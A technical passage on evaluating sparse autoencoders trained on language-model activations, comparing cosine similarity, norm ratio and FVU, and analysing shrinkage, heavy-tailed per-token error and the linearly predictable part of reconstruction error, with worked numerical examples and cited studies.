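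### Cosine and the mean activation

The last row of the table is a weakness of cosine. If all activations share a large mean, any reconstruction that includes the mean points in roughly the right direction. Suppose the mean has a squared norm of 900, and every activation deviates from it by a perpendicular vector with a squared norm of 100. Each activation then has a squared norm of 1,000. An SAE that always outputs the mean gets a cosine of

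900 / (√900 × √1000) ≈ 0.95

on every token, although it explains none of the variance. An SAE that leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, with an error perpendicular to its reconstruction, gets 0.987. Everything from a useless SAE to a perfect one falls between 0.95 and 1. The relative error has the same problem. It is only 10% for the SAE that always outputs the mean, just as the uncentered FVU would be.

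*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same effect in vectors that represent whole texts. When the vectors are not centered, their shared mean inflates the cosine between unrelated texts.

Subtracting the dataset mean from both x and x̂ first fixes this. In the example, the SAE that explains 75% of the variance has a centered cosine of √0.75, or 0.87, which leaves much more room for a better SAE to score higher. The average centered relative error is then the per-token FVU, which has the same problem for activations near the mean. The centered cosine is also undefined if the SAE outputs exactly the mean, because the centered reconstruction is then zero. Evaluation code should count such a token as a failure instead of dropping it.

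### A few large coordinates

Even after centering, a few large coordinates can largely determine the cosine. The cosine is the sum of xᵢx̂ᵢ / (‖x‖‖x̂‖) over all coordinates i, so a coordinate much larger than the others supplies most of the total.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions in four early language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). They split the average cosine between random pairs of Wikipedia tokens into the amount contributed by each coordinate. In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of the total. When they removed the largest contributor from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the recomputed cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones.

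In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others were close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the other coordinates have a typical size of 0.77, a reconstruction that got the large coordinate right and set all the others to zero would have a cosine similarity of about 0.993.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones whose removal changed the models' predictions most. After they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, cosines agreed better with human judgments of word similarity.

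Newer models have the same problem. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested how well cosine and 18 other similarity measures matched human labels when ranking sentence pairs, using 19 models of up to seven billion parameters. In ten models whose variance was spread over many directions, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation. In the nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the margin was 0.055. Projecting out the dominant directions recovered most of cosine's loss in those nine models, while scaling every vector to length one hardly changed the results.

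Both studies compared different texts or tokens with each other, whereas an SAE evaluation compares an activation with its own reconstruction. But cosine uses the same sum over coordinates in both cases, and Delisle and Tan describe PC1's effect on FVU as analogous to these coordinates' effect on cosine. Switching from FVU to cosine therefore weights tokens equally, but not directions. On a token with massive activations, a reconstruction that gets only the massive values right has a cosine near 1. Projecting PC1 out of both vectors before computing the cosine would help, as it does for FVU.

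### Shrinkage

Shrinkage makes reconstructions systematically too short. The penalty that causes it in older SAEs, called the L1 penalty, is λ(z₁ + … + zₘ). Suppose that an activation is g times a latent's direction, which has length one. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

(g − z)² + λz.

This is smallest at z = g − λ/2, or at zero if g is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every active latent and sets the weak ones to zero. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* for a loss that divides the squared error by d, which makes the amount subtracted λd/2.

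Cosine similarity misses most of this error. With λ = 2, an activation with values 10 and 3 along two perpendicular directions is reconstructed as 9 and 2. The cosine is nearly perfect at 0.997, but the norm ratio is 0.88. The relative error is 1.8%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the reduced length.

A norm ratio below 1 is not enough to show shrinkage, because the best length for an imperfect direction is also below 1. With a cosine of 0.90, the ideal norm ratio is 0.90. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a measure called relative reconstruction bias, γ. It is defined so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the MSE:

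γ = (mean of ‖x̂‖²) / (mean of x̂·x).

For a single token, γ is r/c, so it compares the reconstruction's length with the best length for its direction. A value of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. In a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B, SAEs with an L1 penalty on the latents' values had a γ below 1. In the one-layer model, γ fell further as the penalty grew. Gated SAEs, which apply the penalty only to the decision about which latents are active, had a γ close to 1. *SAEBench* also computes γ.

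A low γ is easy to measure and correct, but correcting it does not repair most of the damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an SAE trained with the L1 penalty and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in language model loss between that SAE and the gated SAE. The penalty must therefore also have led the SAE to learn worse directions.

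Comparing a centered cosine with the FVU is a quick check for length errors when a paper doesn't report the norm ratio. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) gives both scores for six SAE designs on centered data, averaging the FVU over data points. For a TopK SAE on CLIP, a model of images and text, the cosine is 0.944. This implies an error of 10.9% at the best length, close to the reported FVU of 11.0%. On Gemma 4, a hierarchical design called H-SAE has the best cosine of the six, 0.945, but the worst FVU, 21.7%. Direction error explains only about 10.7 percentage points of that FVU. A norm ratio that misses its best value by about a third would account for the rest. Shrinkage from H-SAE's L1 penalty may not be the explanation, because the same design shows no such gap on CLIP.

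### Whether the model uses length

It would be right to ignore an activation's length if length made no difference to the model. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler argue for ignoring it because layer normalization removes length, so the later layers respond only to direction.

The first step is sound for any single layer, but the length it refers to is measured from zero, not from the mean. If the mean activation is (10, 6), the activations (14, 8) and (18, 10) deviate from it by (4, 2) and (8, 4). These deviations differ only in length, but the activations point in different directions, so normalization would not make them equal. A centered norm ratio can therefore measure a difference that the next layer receives.

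The second step leaves out the residual stream, which keeps its length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same layer output turns a short vector more than a long one. For example, if the residual stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 2), the direction turns by 11 degrees. If an SAE shortens the vector to (5, 0), the layer still adds (0, 2), but the direction turns by 22 degrees. The next layer then receives the wrong direction, even though the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 1.

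The size of this effect depends on how much the later layers add. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The contributions drop sharply near the middle of the model and stay small until the last few layers. A length error should therefore do more harm in the first half, because the next layers still make large relative changes.

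Naihin and Stambler tested how much an activation's length matters, without using an SAE. At three layers of Qwen3-8B, they took 500 random pairs of tokens and replaced either the direction or the length of one token's activation with the other's. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence. Swapping directions caused 87 to 2,560 times as much divergence as swapping lengths. The ratio grew with depth, which they attribute to length having fewer remaining layers in which to influence direction.

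These ratios exaggerate the difference because the two swaps are not the same size. If two tokens have a cosine of 0.3, giving one the other's direction produces a relative error of 1.4. If their norms differ by 20%, swapping the norms produces an error of only 0.04. A second test, with larger norm changes, compared a random direction at the original norm with the original direction at 0.5 to 5 times the norm. The random direction caused 2.2 times as much divergence at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Direction still mattered more, but at layer 9 the large norm errors caused almost half as much divergence as a random direction.

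### Selecting latents by cosine

A weaker claim is that length should have less influence on which latents an SAE uses. In a standard encoder, a latent's score is the inner product of the activation with the latent's encoder direction w, which is proportional to the activation's length. Naihin and Stambler replaced it with

score = s × ‖x − b‖ᵃ × cos(x − b, w) + offset,

where b is the decoder's offset and training learns the scale s and the exponent a. With a = 1 the score is an inner product, and with a = 0 it is a pure cosine. One version learns a single exponent for the whole SAE and another learns one for each latent. The decoder and the squared-error loss stay the same, so the SAE still has to reproduce the length.

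They trained each version on 500 million tokens from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 80 active per token. They then measured how accurately the single best latent detected a concept, averaged over eight classification tasks.

| Encoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Learned exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.0% | 66.7% | – |
| Cosine, one exponent | 76.9% | 80.8% | 0.26 |
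| Cosine, exponent per latent | 77.1% | 81.3% | 0.08 on average |

The variance explained doesn't reflect the 14-point difference in accuracy, most of which comes from latents that the standard SAE doesn't have. Restricting both SAEs to the 8,661 latents they had in common reduced the difference to 2 points.

On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. Even if the reconstructions pointed in exactly the right direction, that norm ratio would mean a relative error of 72, or 7,200%. Errors that large on a quarter of all tokens are hard to reconcile with 77% of the variance explained, so the two figures probably come from different sets of tokens or different ways of averaging.

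In an early, shorter run, pure cosine scoring explained only 0.9% of the variance and left 97% of the latents permanently inactive, because scores between −1 and 1 are too small to build a reconstruction of the right length. With a learned scale but no exponent, the variance explained was 45%. The learned exponents are small but mostly nonzero, so even these SAEs need some information about length.

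The advantage also has limits. A language model independently rated the latents of all three SAEs about equally interpretable, at around 20%. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at recognizing sentiment. On Gemma-2-2B, the gain in accuracy was only 3.4 points, and it disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. When Naihin and Stambler randomly rescaled activations by factors of 0.5 to 2 during training, the cosine SAE lost 4.5 to 5.8% of variance explained, compared with 1.8 to 3.4% for the standard SAE.

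These results are a good reason to reduce the influence of length on the choice of latents, at least in models with RMSNorm. But they don't justify leaving length out of a reconstruction score, because every SAE in the comparison was trained with a loss that penalizes length errors.

### Using the measures alongside FVU

Cosine similarity and the norm ratio can distinguish errors that have the same squared error. A relative squared error of 19% can come from a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.90 and the best possible length, or from one with a perfect direction that is 44% too short or 44% too long. In the first case, the reconstruction is missing part of the activation, while a single rescaling could fix either of the others. Average cosine similarity also reveals poor directions on ordinary tokens when a few high-norm tokens dominate the FVU.

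An SAE that outputs only the mean activation can look good on uncentered cosine similarity and relative error, but its FVU is 100%. FVU also rises when an SAE makes large errors on rare tokens. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activations of 99 tokens perfectly, and doubles the length of one activation whose norm is 50 times that of the others. The average cosine is 1 and the average norm ratio is 1.01, but the FVU is at least 96%.

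With the mean subtracted from both vectors, FVU is the average of 1 − 2rc + r² over tokens, where c is the cosine and r is the norm ratio, weighted by each token's squared distance from the mean. The average cosine and average norm ratio don't determine FVU, because averaging discards which tokens had the errors and how far those tokens were from the mean.

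## The spread of error across tokens

An SAE with an FVU of 20% might leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained on every token, or it might reconstruct most tokens well and fail badly on a few. Average scores can't distinguish these cases. This matters to anyone who studies particular texts, because the error on those texts may be far from the average.

### Describing a heavy tail

A distribution of errors has a heavy tail if very large errors are more common than in an exponential distribution, where the share of tokens with an error above t is e^(−t/mean). If 1% of tokens have an error above some value, then 0.01% have an error above twice that value in an exponential distribution, compared with 0.35% in a power law where the share falls in proportion to t^(−1.5).

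Three statistics help describe the tail. The median is the error on the middle token, and a heavy tail pulls the mean well above it. An upper percentile gives the error that a small share of tokens exceeds. The share of total error from the worst 1% of tokens measures how much of the MSE comes from the tail.

| Distribution of error | Median ÷ mean | Share held by worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Same error on every token | 1 | 1% |
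| Exponential | 0.69 | 5.6% |
| Power law with exponent 1.5 | 0.53 | 22% |

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the same 1,000 tokens, whose activations have a variance of 100. SAE A has a squared error of 10 on 250 tokens, 20 on 500 and 30 on 250. SAE B has an error of 10 on 990 tokens and 1,010 on the other ten.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 20 | 20 |
| FVU | 20% | 20% |
| Median error | 20 | 10 |
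| 95th percentile | 30 | 10 |
| 99.5th percentile | 30 | 1,010 |
| Share held by worst 1% | 1.5% | 50.5% |

Autoencoder B has half the median error of autoencoder A, but the error on B's ten worst tokens is about 50 times B's average. The 95th percentile doesn't reflect these failures because they affect only 1% of tokens. B is the better choice for studying ordinary text, unless the researcher is interested in those ten tokens.

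### Absolute and relative error

Squared error can have a heavy tail across tokens even when the SAE has the same relative error on every token, because massive activations have much larger norms than the rest.

The tokens with the largest absolute errors may even have the smallest relative errors. Consider 1,000 tokens of three kinds:

| Kind of token | Number | Squared norm | Squared error | Relative error | Share of total error |
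|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 43% |
| High-norm | 10 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 1% | 55% |
| Hard | 10 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 2% |

The worst 1% of tokens by squared error are all high-norm tokens, even though the SAE captures 99% of the squared length of their activations. Ranking by relative error instead selects only the hard tokens, on which the SAE captures almost none of the squared length.

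Gao and colleagues found that the first token of each passage was extremely easy to reconstruct, as measured by normalized MSE. At most layers of GPT-2, however, first tokens had norms more than ten times those of other tokens, so their squared norms were more than 100 times as large. At the activations' original scale, a first token therefore has a larger squared error than an ordinary token unless its relative squared error is less than a hundredth of the ordinary token's.

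The share of total error held by the worst 1% of tokens is less useful for relative error. Outputting zero gives a relative error of 100%, so a token exceeds 100% only if its reconstruction is worse than outputting zero. If the average is 20% and no token exceeds 100%, the worst 1% of tokens can hold at most 5% of the total, even if the SAE captures nothing on them. The share of tokens with a relative error above, say, 50% shows such failures more clearly.

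The median per-token FVU is also safer than the average, because a few tokens very close to the mean activation hardly affect it.

### Larger SAEs and the same hard tokens

A larger SAE usually has a lower average error, but the average doesn't show whether the error also drops on the tokens that smaller SAEs reconstruct worst. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing the errors of different SAEs on the same tokens.

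They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, through the model. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. For the comparison across sizes, they used *Gemma Scope* SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with an L0 near 60. These SAEs range from about 16,000 latents to about a million. For each pair, they looked for the constant c that gives the best prediction

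error of larger SAE on a token ≈ c × error of smaller SAE on that token,

where both errors are squared lengths. They then measured R², the fraction of the variation in the larger SAE's errors that this prediction explains.

Engels and colleagues describe the R² as high overall and lower for pairs of SAEs that differ more in size, but they give no specific values in the text. They conclude that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

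Suppose the smaller SAE has errors of 10, 20 and 60 on three tokens, and the larger SAE has errors of 8, 16 and 48. Multiplying the smaller SAE's errors by c = 0.8 predicts the larger SAE's errors exactly, so R² is 1. The larger SAE has 20% less error on every token, but the hardest token still has six times the error of the easiest and accounts for two-thirds of the total. When R² is close to 1 and the prediction needs no added constant, scaling reduces the largest errors by about the same proportion as the rest.

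R² gives most weight to tokens whose errors are far from the average, so a few extreme errors that both SAEs share could produce a high R² even if their errors on all other tokens were unrelated. Engels and colleagues also illustrated the correlation by plotting the errors of SAEs of several sizes on 100 tokens, so a few extreme tokens probably don't fully explain it. A rank correlation would test this directly, because it uses only the tokens' ranking by error.

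Using SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the size of each token's error from the activation's norm, the token's identity, the number of active latents and the model's own loss. A linear prediction from the full activation worked much better than any of these, except that token identity worked best in the first few layers. In later layers, the size of the error must therefore depend on more than the activation's norm and the token's identity.

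Engels and colleagues suggest that the same tokens stay hard to reconstruct because only part of the error comes from directions the SAE has yet to learn, which more latents can reduce. The rest might come from dense structure that no sparse sum captures, or from mistakes the SAE makes with directions it has learned, and neither would shrink much with size. Consistent with this, the component of each token's error that a linear map couldn't predict from the activation stayed mostly constant as the SAEs grew. Using the size of this component to help predict a larger SAE's errors reduced the unexplained variation by up to 5%.

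If the pattern holds elsewhere, researchers could use a small SAE to find the texts on which a much larger one will probably fail, before training the larger one. But the comparison covers one layer of one model, and all the SAEs share a design and similar training data. Some of the shared failures may come from these similarities, so SAEs of another design could fail on different tokens.

### Position in the text

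*Gemma Scope* reports how error changes with position for SAEs in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. Even with the start token excluded, the squared error is close to zero at the beginning of a passage and rises quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it keeps rising but gradually levels off. For attention outputs, it is nearly flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly.

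*Gemma Scope* suggests that attention outputs get harder to reconstruct at later positions because attention has more earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do a lot of local work, such as recognizing short phrases. Gao and colleagues also found later positions harder to reconstruct and suggest that the residual stream contains more features there.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that early positions should be easy to reconstruct because they have few possible activations. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the position right after the start token has at most one activation per vocabulary token, or about 50,000 for GPT-2. The next position has up to 50,000². Every training passage includes an activation from the small first set, so the SAE trains on the common ones many times.

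Lower error on early tokens makes SAEs score better on short test passages, even in models without massive activations. Suppose an SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 10% on the first 20 tokens of a passage and 30% on the rest, with the same variance at every position. Its overall FVU is 24% on passages of 64 tokens and almost 30% on passages of 1,024 tokens.

### Word frequency and kind of text

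Training on squared error weights each word sequence in proportion to how often it appears. Dooms and Wilhelm found that some short sequences appear more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. In the forum version of *Tokenized SAEs*, they estimate that there are about 2,000 such sequences.

To test whether this imbalance affects reconstruction, they gave GPT-2 single tokens, each preceded only by the start token, and measured the error of a public set of SAEs at layers 5, 8 and 11. Tokens that were more frequent in OpenWebText had lower error. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens that the SAEs already reconstruct well. The test doesn't measure the size of the effect in ordinary passages, where the activation also depends on earlier text.

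The number of latents that represent single tokens may explain this. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that in the first layer of GPT-2, 5.7% of such latents correspond to the 1,000 most frequent tokens, 66.5% to tokens ranked from 1,000 to 10,000, and 27.8% to rarer ones. According to the paper, the middle group is favored because very common words depend more on context and rare tokens have to share latents.

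However, these groups differ greatly in size. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the 1,000 most frequent tokens have about three-quarters as many single-token latents per token as the middle group, and the rare tokens have about a tenth as many. Rare tokens are therefore at the clearest disadvantage, which fits their higher reconstruction error.

Dooms and Wilhelm tried to reduce the need for latents to represent the current token by giving the SAE a table with one learned vector per vocabulary token. The decoder looks up the current token's vector and adds it to the usual sum of latents, while the encoder stays the same. On GPT-2, these SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Much of what an ordinary SAE reconstructs must therefore be information about the current token. But the improvement is an average, so it could have come mostly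 from common tokens without changing the tail of the error distribution.

An SAE can also do worse on a whole category of text. *Gemma Scope* compares subsets of the Pile by how much the model's loss rises when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. The SAEs did best on DeepMind Mathematics, which contains formulaic math problems, and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers suggest the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text.

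### Published measurements of the tail

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 report how error is distributed over individual tokens. The closest results are for a few groups of tokens, split by norm. Using such a split, Delisle and Tan found that 0.8% of tokens produced more than 98% of a *Qwen-Scope* SAE's squared error.

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler sorted tokens into quarters by norm and calculated the variance explained within each quarter. They did this for three SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a standard one and two that choose latents mainly by cosine similarity.

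| Tokens by norm | Standard | Cosine, one exponent | Cosine, exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 73.8% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Second quarter | 76.3% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Third quarter | 77.8% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| Highest quarter | −18,350% | 32.9% | 25.2% |

All three SAEs explain about 77% of the variance overall, but even the cosine SAEs explain only a third or less in the highest quarter. An SAE that another group trained independently explained −13,600% of the variance there, so the standard SAE's failure was not specific to one training run.

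Naihin and Stambler say that the standard SAE's overall score can still be 77% because the variance within the highest-norm quarter of tokens is small. But for both figures to hold on the same tokens, that variance would have to be less than 0.5% of the total. This is implausible because these tokens have the largest and most varied norms, so the table is better evidence of which tokens the SAE reconstructs badly than of how much they add to the total error.

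Even a quarter of the tokens is a large group to average over. If 0.8% of all tokens have massive activations, they make up only about 3% of the highest quarter but could produce most of its error. Percentiles of the error would show whether the SAE fails on most of the tokens in that quarter or only a few.

### How a tail affects evaluation

When rare tokens produce much of the error, a score from a small sample depends on whether the sample includes any of them. Suppose an SAE has a squared error of 10 on ordinary tokens and 100,000 on one token in 10,000, so its true MSE is about 20. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no high-error tokens, and its measured MSE is then 10. If it contains one, the measured MSE is about 110. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains about 10 high-error tokens, give or take 3, so the measured MSE is usually between 17 and 23.

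This calculation assumes that bad tokens occur independently. If they cluster in certain documents, the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. *Gemma Scope* evaluates its SAEs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about two million tokens. If an SAE failed on only one passage in 2,000, a sample of that size would have a 36% chance of missing the failure. To estimate the uncertainty of a score, researchers should therefore resample whole documents rather than single tokens.

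A comparison between two SAEs is more reliable if both are scored on the same tokens. If both SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly, as Engels and colleagues found, an unrepresentative sample shifts both scores in the same direction.

A larger sample doesn't make a failure on one rare kind of text easier to see in the average, because that text still gets little weight. Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on most text but 100% on a language that makes up 0.1% of the test set. If the variance is the same across all the text, the overall figure is 20.08%. This kind of failure could occur on unusual text such as the malware request in scrambled spelling, where error nodes hid the mechanism from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues.

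To find these failures, researchers need to score each language, subject or format separately, using enough text from each. A list of the tokens with the largest relative errors, in context, can also reveal failures in categories that nobody thought to test.

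## Structure in the error that a linear map can predict

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct could be noise or could have structure. Engels and colleagues tested this by using linear regression to predict the error from the activation. They predicted most of the variation in the error's size and a substantial part of the error vector. Some of the predictable part probably consists of directions the SAE hasn't yet learned. But a linear map can also predict much of an error that is pure noise, so we can't tell from the regressions alone what the SAE missed.

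### Predicting the size of the error

Engels and colleagues studied 329 public SAEs from *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same passages as in their comparison of SAE sizes, fitting each regression on 150,000 activations and testing it on the other 97,000. Each activation has fewer than 5,000 coordinates, so 150,000 examples are enough to avoid overfitting.

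The first regression predicts the squared length of the error e from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant.

For most SAEs, R² was between 70% and 95%. It was low in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few. Wider SAEs and SAEs with a lower L0 tended to have less predictable error sizes.

This is surprising because squared length is not a linear function of a vector. Engels and colleagues suggest that the prediction works because the error is mostly a sum of latents that the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose there are two such latents, one that adds (2, 0) to the error when active and one that adds (0, 3). The possible errors are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), with squared lengths of 0, 4, 9 and 13. Each squared length equals 2e₁ + 3e₂, a linear function of the error's components e₁ and e₂. If the latents overlap or their values vary, the prediction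 is only approximate.

Another possible explanation is that an SAE does badly on some kinds of text, such as text in a rare language, and the activation has a direction that indicates the language. A weighted sum could then predict where the error is large, whatever the error consists of.

### Predicting the error vector

The second regression predicts the whole error vector:

e ≈ Bx + c,

where B is a d × d matrix and c is a constant vector. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE. It fell as the SAE got wider and as L0 increased.

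These values are averages over coordinates, with equal weight on each. Suppose the error has a variance of 90 in one coordinate and 10 in another, and the map explains 20% of the first and 80% of the second. The average R² is 50%, but the map explains only 18 + 8 = 26% of the total variance. Engels and colleagues summarize their result by saying that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an average over coordinates doesn't establish that share of the total.

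### Linear and nonlinear error

The prediction Bx + c is the linear error, and the remainder, e − Bx − c, is the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the FVU that remains after adding the linear error to the reconstruction. If the average error is zero and R² is the share of the error's total variance that the map explains, then

nonlinear FVU = FVU × (1 − R²).

For example, an SAE with an FVU of 30% and an R² of 60% has a nonlinear FVU of 12%. So does an SAE with an FVU of 20% and an R² of 40%.

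The measurements at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B follow this pattern. At a fixed L0, wider SAEs have less error and a linear map can predict a smaller share of it, so the nonlinear FVU stays roughly constant, but it falls when L0 increases. At other layers, the nonlinear FVU also seems to fall somewhat with width, but there are too few SAEs to be sure.

For SAEs at layer 20 with an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total FVU. Shi and colleagues give it as

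FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

This formula gives an FVU of about 31% with 16,384 latents, 22% with a million, and never less than 18.6%. In the SAE with 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal in size, so the nonlinear FVU must be roughly 15 or 16%. If both trends continued indefinitely, the linear error would fall to around 3 percentage points. This extrapolates well beyond the widths that anyone has tested, and an SAE of another design might have a different floor.

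A low nonlinear FVU doesn't mean an SAE is good. If an SAE always outputs the mean μ, its error is x − μ, which is linear in x, so its nonlinear FVU is zero. Principal component analysis and any other linear reconstruction method also have zero nonlinear FVU. Because x is a linear function of itself, the nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction x̂ that a linear map of x can't predict, with the sign reversed. An SAE has nonlinear error only because its encoder switches latents on and off, which it has to do to be sparse.

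### A missed direction and missed noise

Two simple cases show why linear predictability is hard to interpret. In the first, an SAE reconstructs everything except one direction u, and always outputs the mean there. The error is then

e = (u·(x − μ)) u,

which is a linear function of x, so R² is 100%. This happens with the four activations (14, 8), (12, 10), (6, 4) and (8, 2) if the SAE captures only PC1. The first coordinate of the error is always (x₁ − x₂ − 4)/2, and the second is the negative of the first.

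In the second case, the activation along some direction is the sum of a signal with variance v and independent noise with variance s. "Noise" here means a component with no sparse structure for an SAE to learn. The SAE reproduces the signal exactly, so its error is the noise. The covariance of the noise with the activation is s, and the variance of the activation is s + v, so

R² = s² / (s × (s + v)) = s / (s + v).

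If the noise and the signal have equal variance, a linear map from the activation predicts half of the noise's variance, because an unusually large activation is likely to contain unusually large noise. If the signal has nine times the variance of the noise, the map predicts 10% of the noise's variance.

The share of the error that a linear map can predict can be much higher in a space with many directions. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, while the signal has a variance of 99 in ten of them and 0.1 in the other 90. R² is 1% in each of the first ten directions and 91% in each of the rest, for an average of 82%. A linear map can therefore predict most of the SAE's error even though the SAE has learned everything it could.

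The same formula applies if the missing component is a real latent and v is the variance that other latents contribute along its direction. A missed latent can therefore have a low R² if it shares its direction with stronger latents that the SAE has learned.

### Tests on the two parts

Engels and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ. They trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the layer 20 SAE with 16,384 latents, for about 100 million tokens. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error.

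They then had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each latent. The latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher than those from the nonlinear error. The squared length of the linear error was also easier to predict from the activation than that of the nonlinear error.

The linear error has an advantage in all these tests regardless of where the error came from. If the activation is a sparse sum z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, then

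Bx = z₁(Bf₁) + z₂(Bf₂) + …,

which is a sparse sum with the same values. In the noise example, the linear error along each direction is a scaled-down copy of the activation. A new SAE trained on it could find latents that the original SAE had already reconstructed perfectly. The observed advantages are small and only weak evidence that the linear error contains missed latents.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction and inserted the result into Gemma 2 9B, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The linear error may have reduced the loss by slightly more than in proportion to its size.

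They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error by replacing the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit. The encoder computes all the latents' values in one step, while gradient pursuit picks latents one at a time and readjusts their values as it goes. With the same directions and the same number of latents per token, gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. The encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main source of nonlinear error, though gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best set of latents either.

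Another experiment tried to predict the error from the reconstructions of SAEs for the previous layer's residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs added to it. These reconstructions predicted 6 to 10% of the total error at layer 20 and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. This could help researchers trace how latents influence one another, because it replaces a little of the unexplained error with known latents.

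The layer 20 SAE's reconstruction predicted 50% of its nonlinear error. This result is only weak evidence about the activations, because the nonlinear error is defined by subtracting that reconstruction from a linear function of x.

### Latents not yet learned

Shrinkage is the simplest explanation for the linear error, but it cannot be the whole explanation. An error that is a fixed fraction of the activation is perfectly linear, and the *Gemma Scope* reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage alone were responsible, the linear error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the two.

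The best evidence that the linear error contains missed latents is that it shrinks as SAEs get wider. An SAE with more latents can learn more directions, but adding latents would not remove noise.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found a similar effect without adding latents. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models using only medical text, and compared them with the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, which have to cover all kinds of text. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance, and a linear map predicted less of their error. We would expect this if the general SAEs were missing medical latents.

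A general SAE is most likely to miss rare latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Two of the three low-recovery designs still explained about 71% of the variance, according to Shi and colleagues.

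*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes a way to add missing latents to an SAE without retraining it. A second SAE learns to reconstruct the first one's error on text from one field, and the final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

However, more latents might not always help. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers concepts that occupy a curved surface, or manifold, in activation space instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep reducing its loss by adding latents to a common manifold, each covering a smaller patch. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because most of its latents went to a single manifold.

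The simulation assumed that each additional latent on the manifold keeps reducing the loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained real SAEs on spheres of fixed radius, the loss on some spheres kept falling as thousands of latents were added. But when the distance from the center also varied, which they consider more realistic, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They leave open whether SAEs trained on language models waste latents on manifolds.

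### Dense and curved structure

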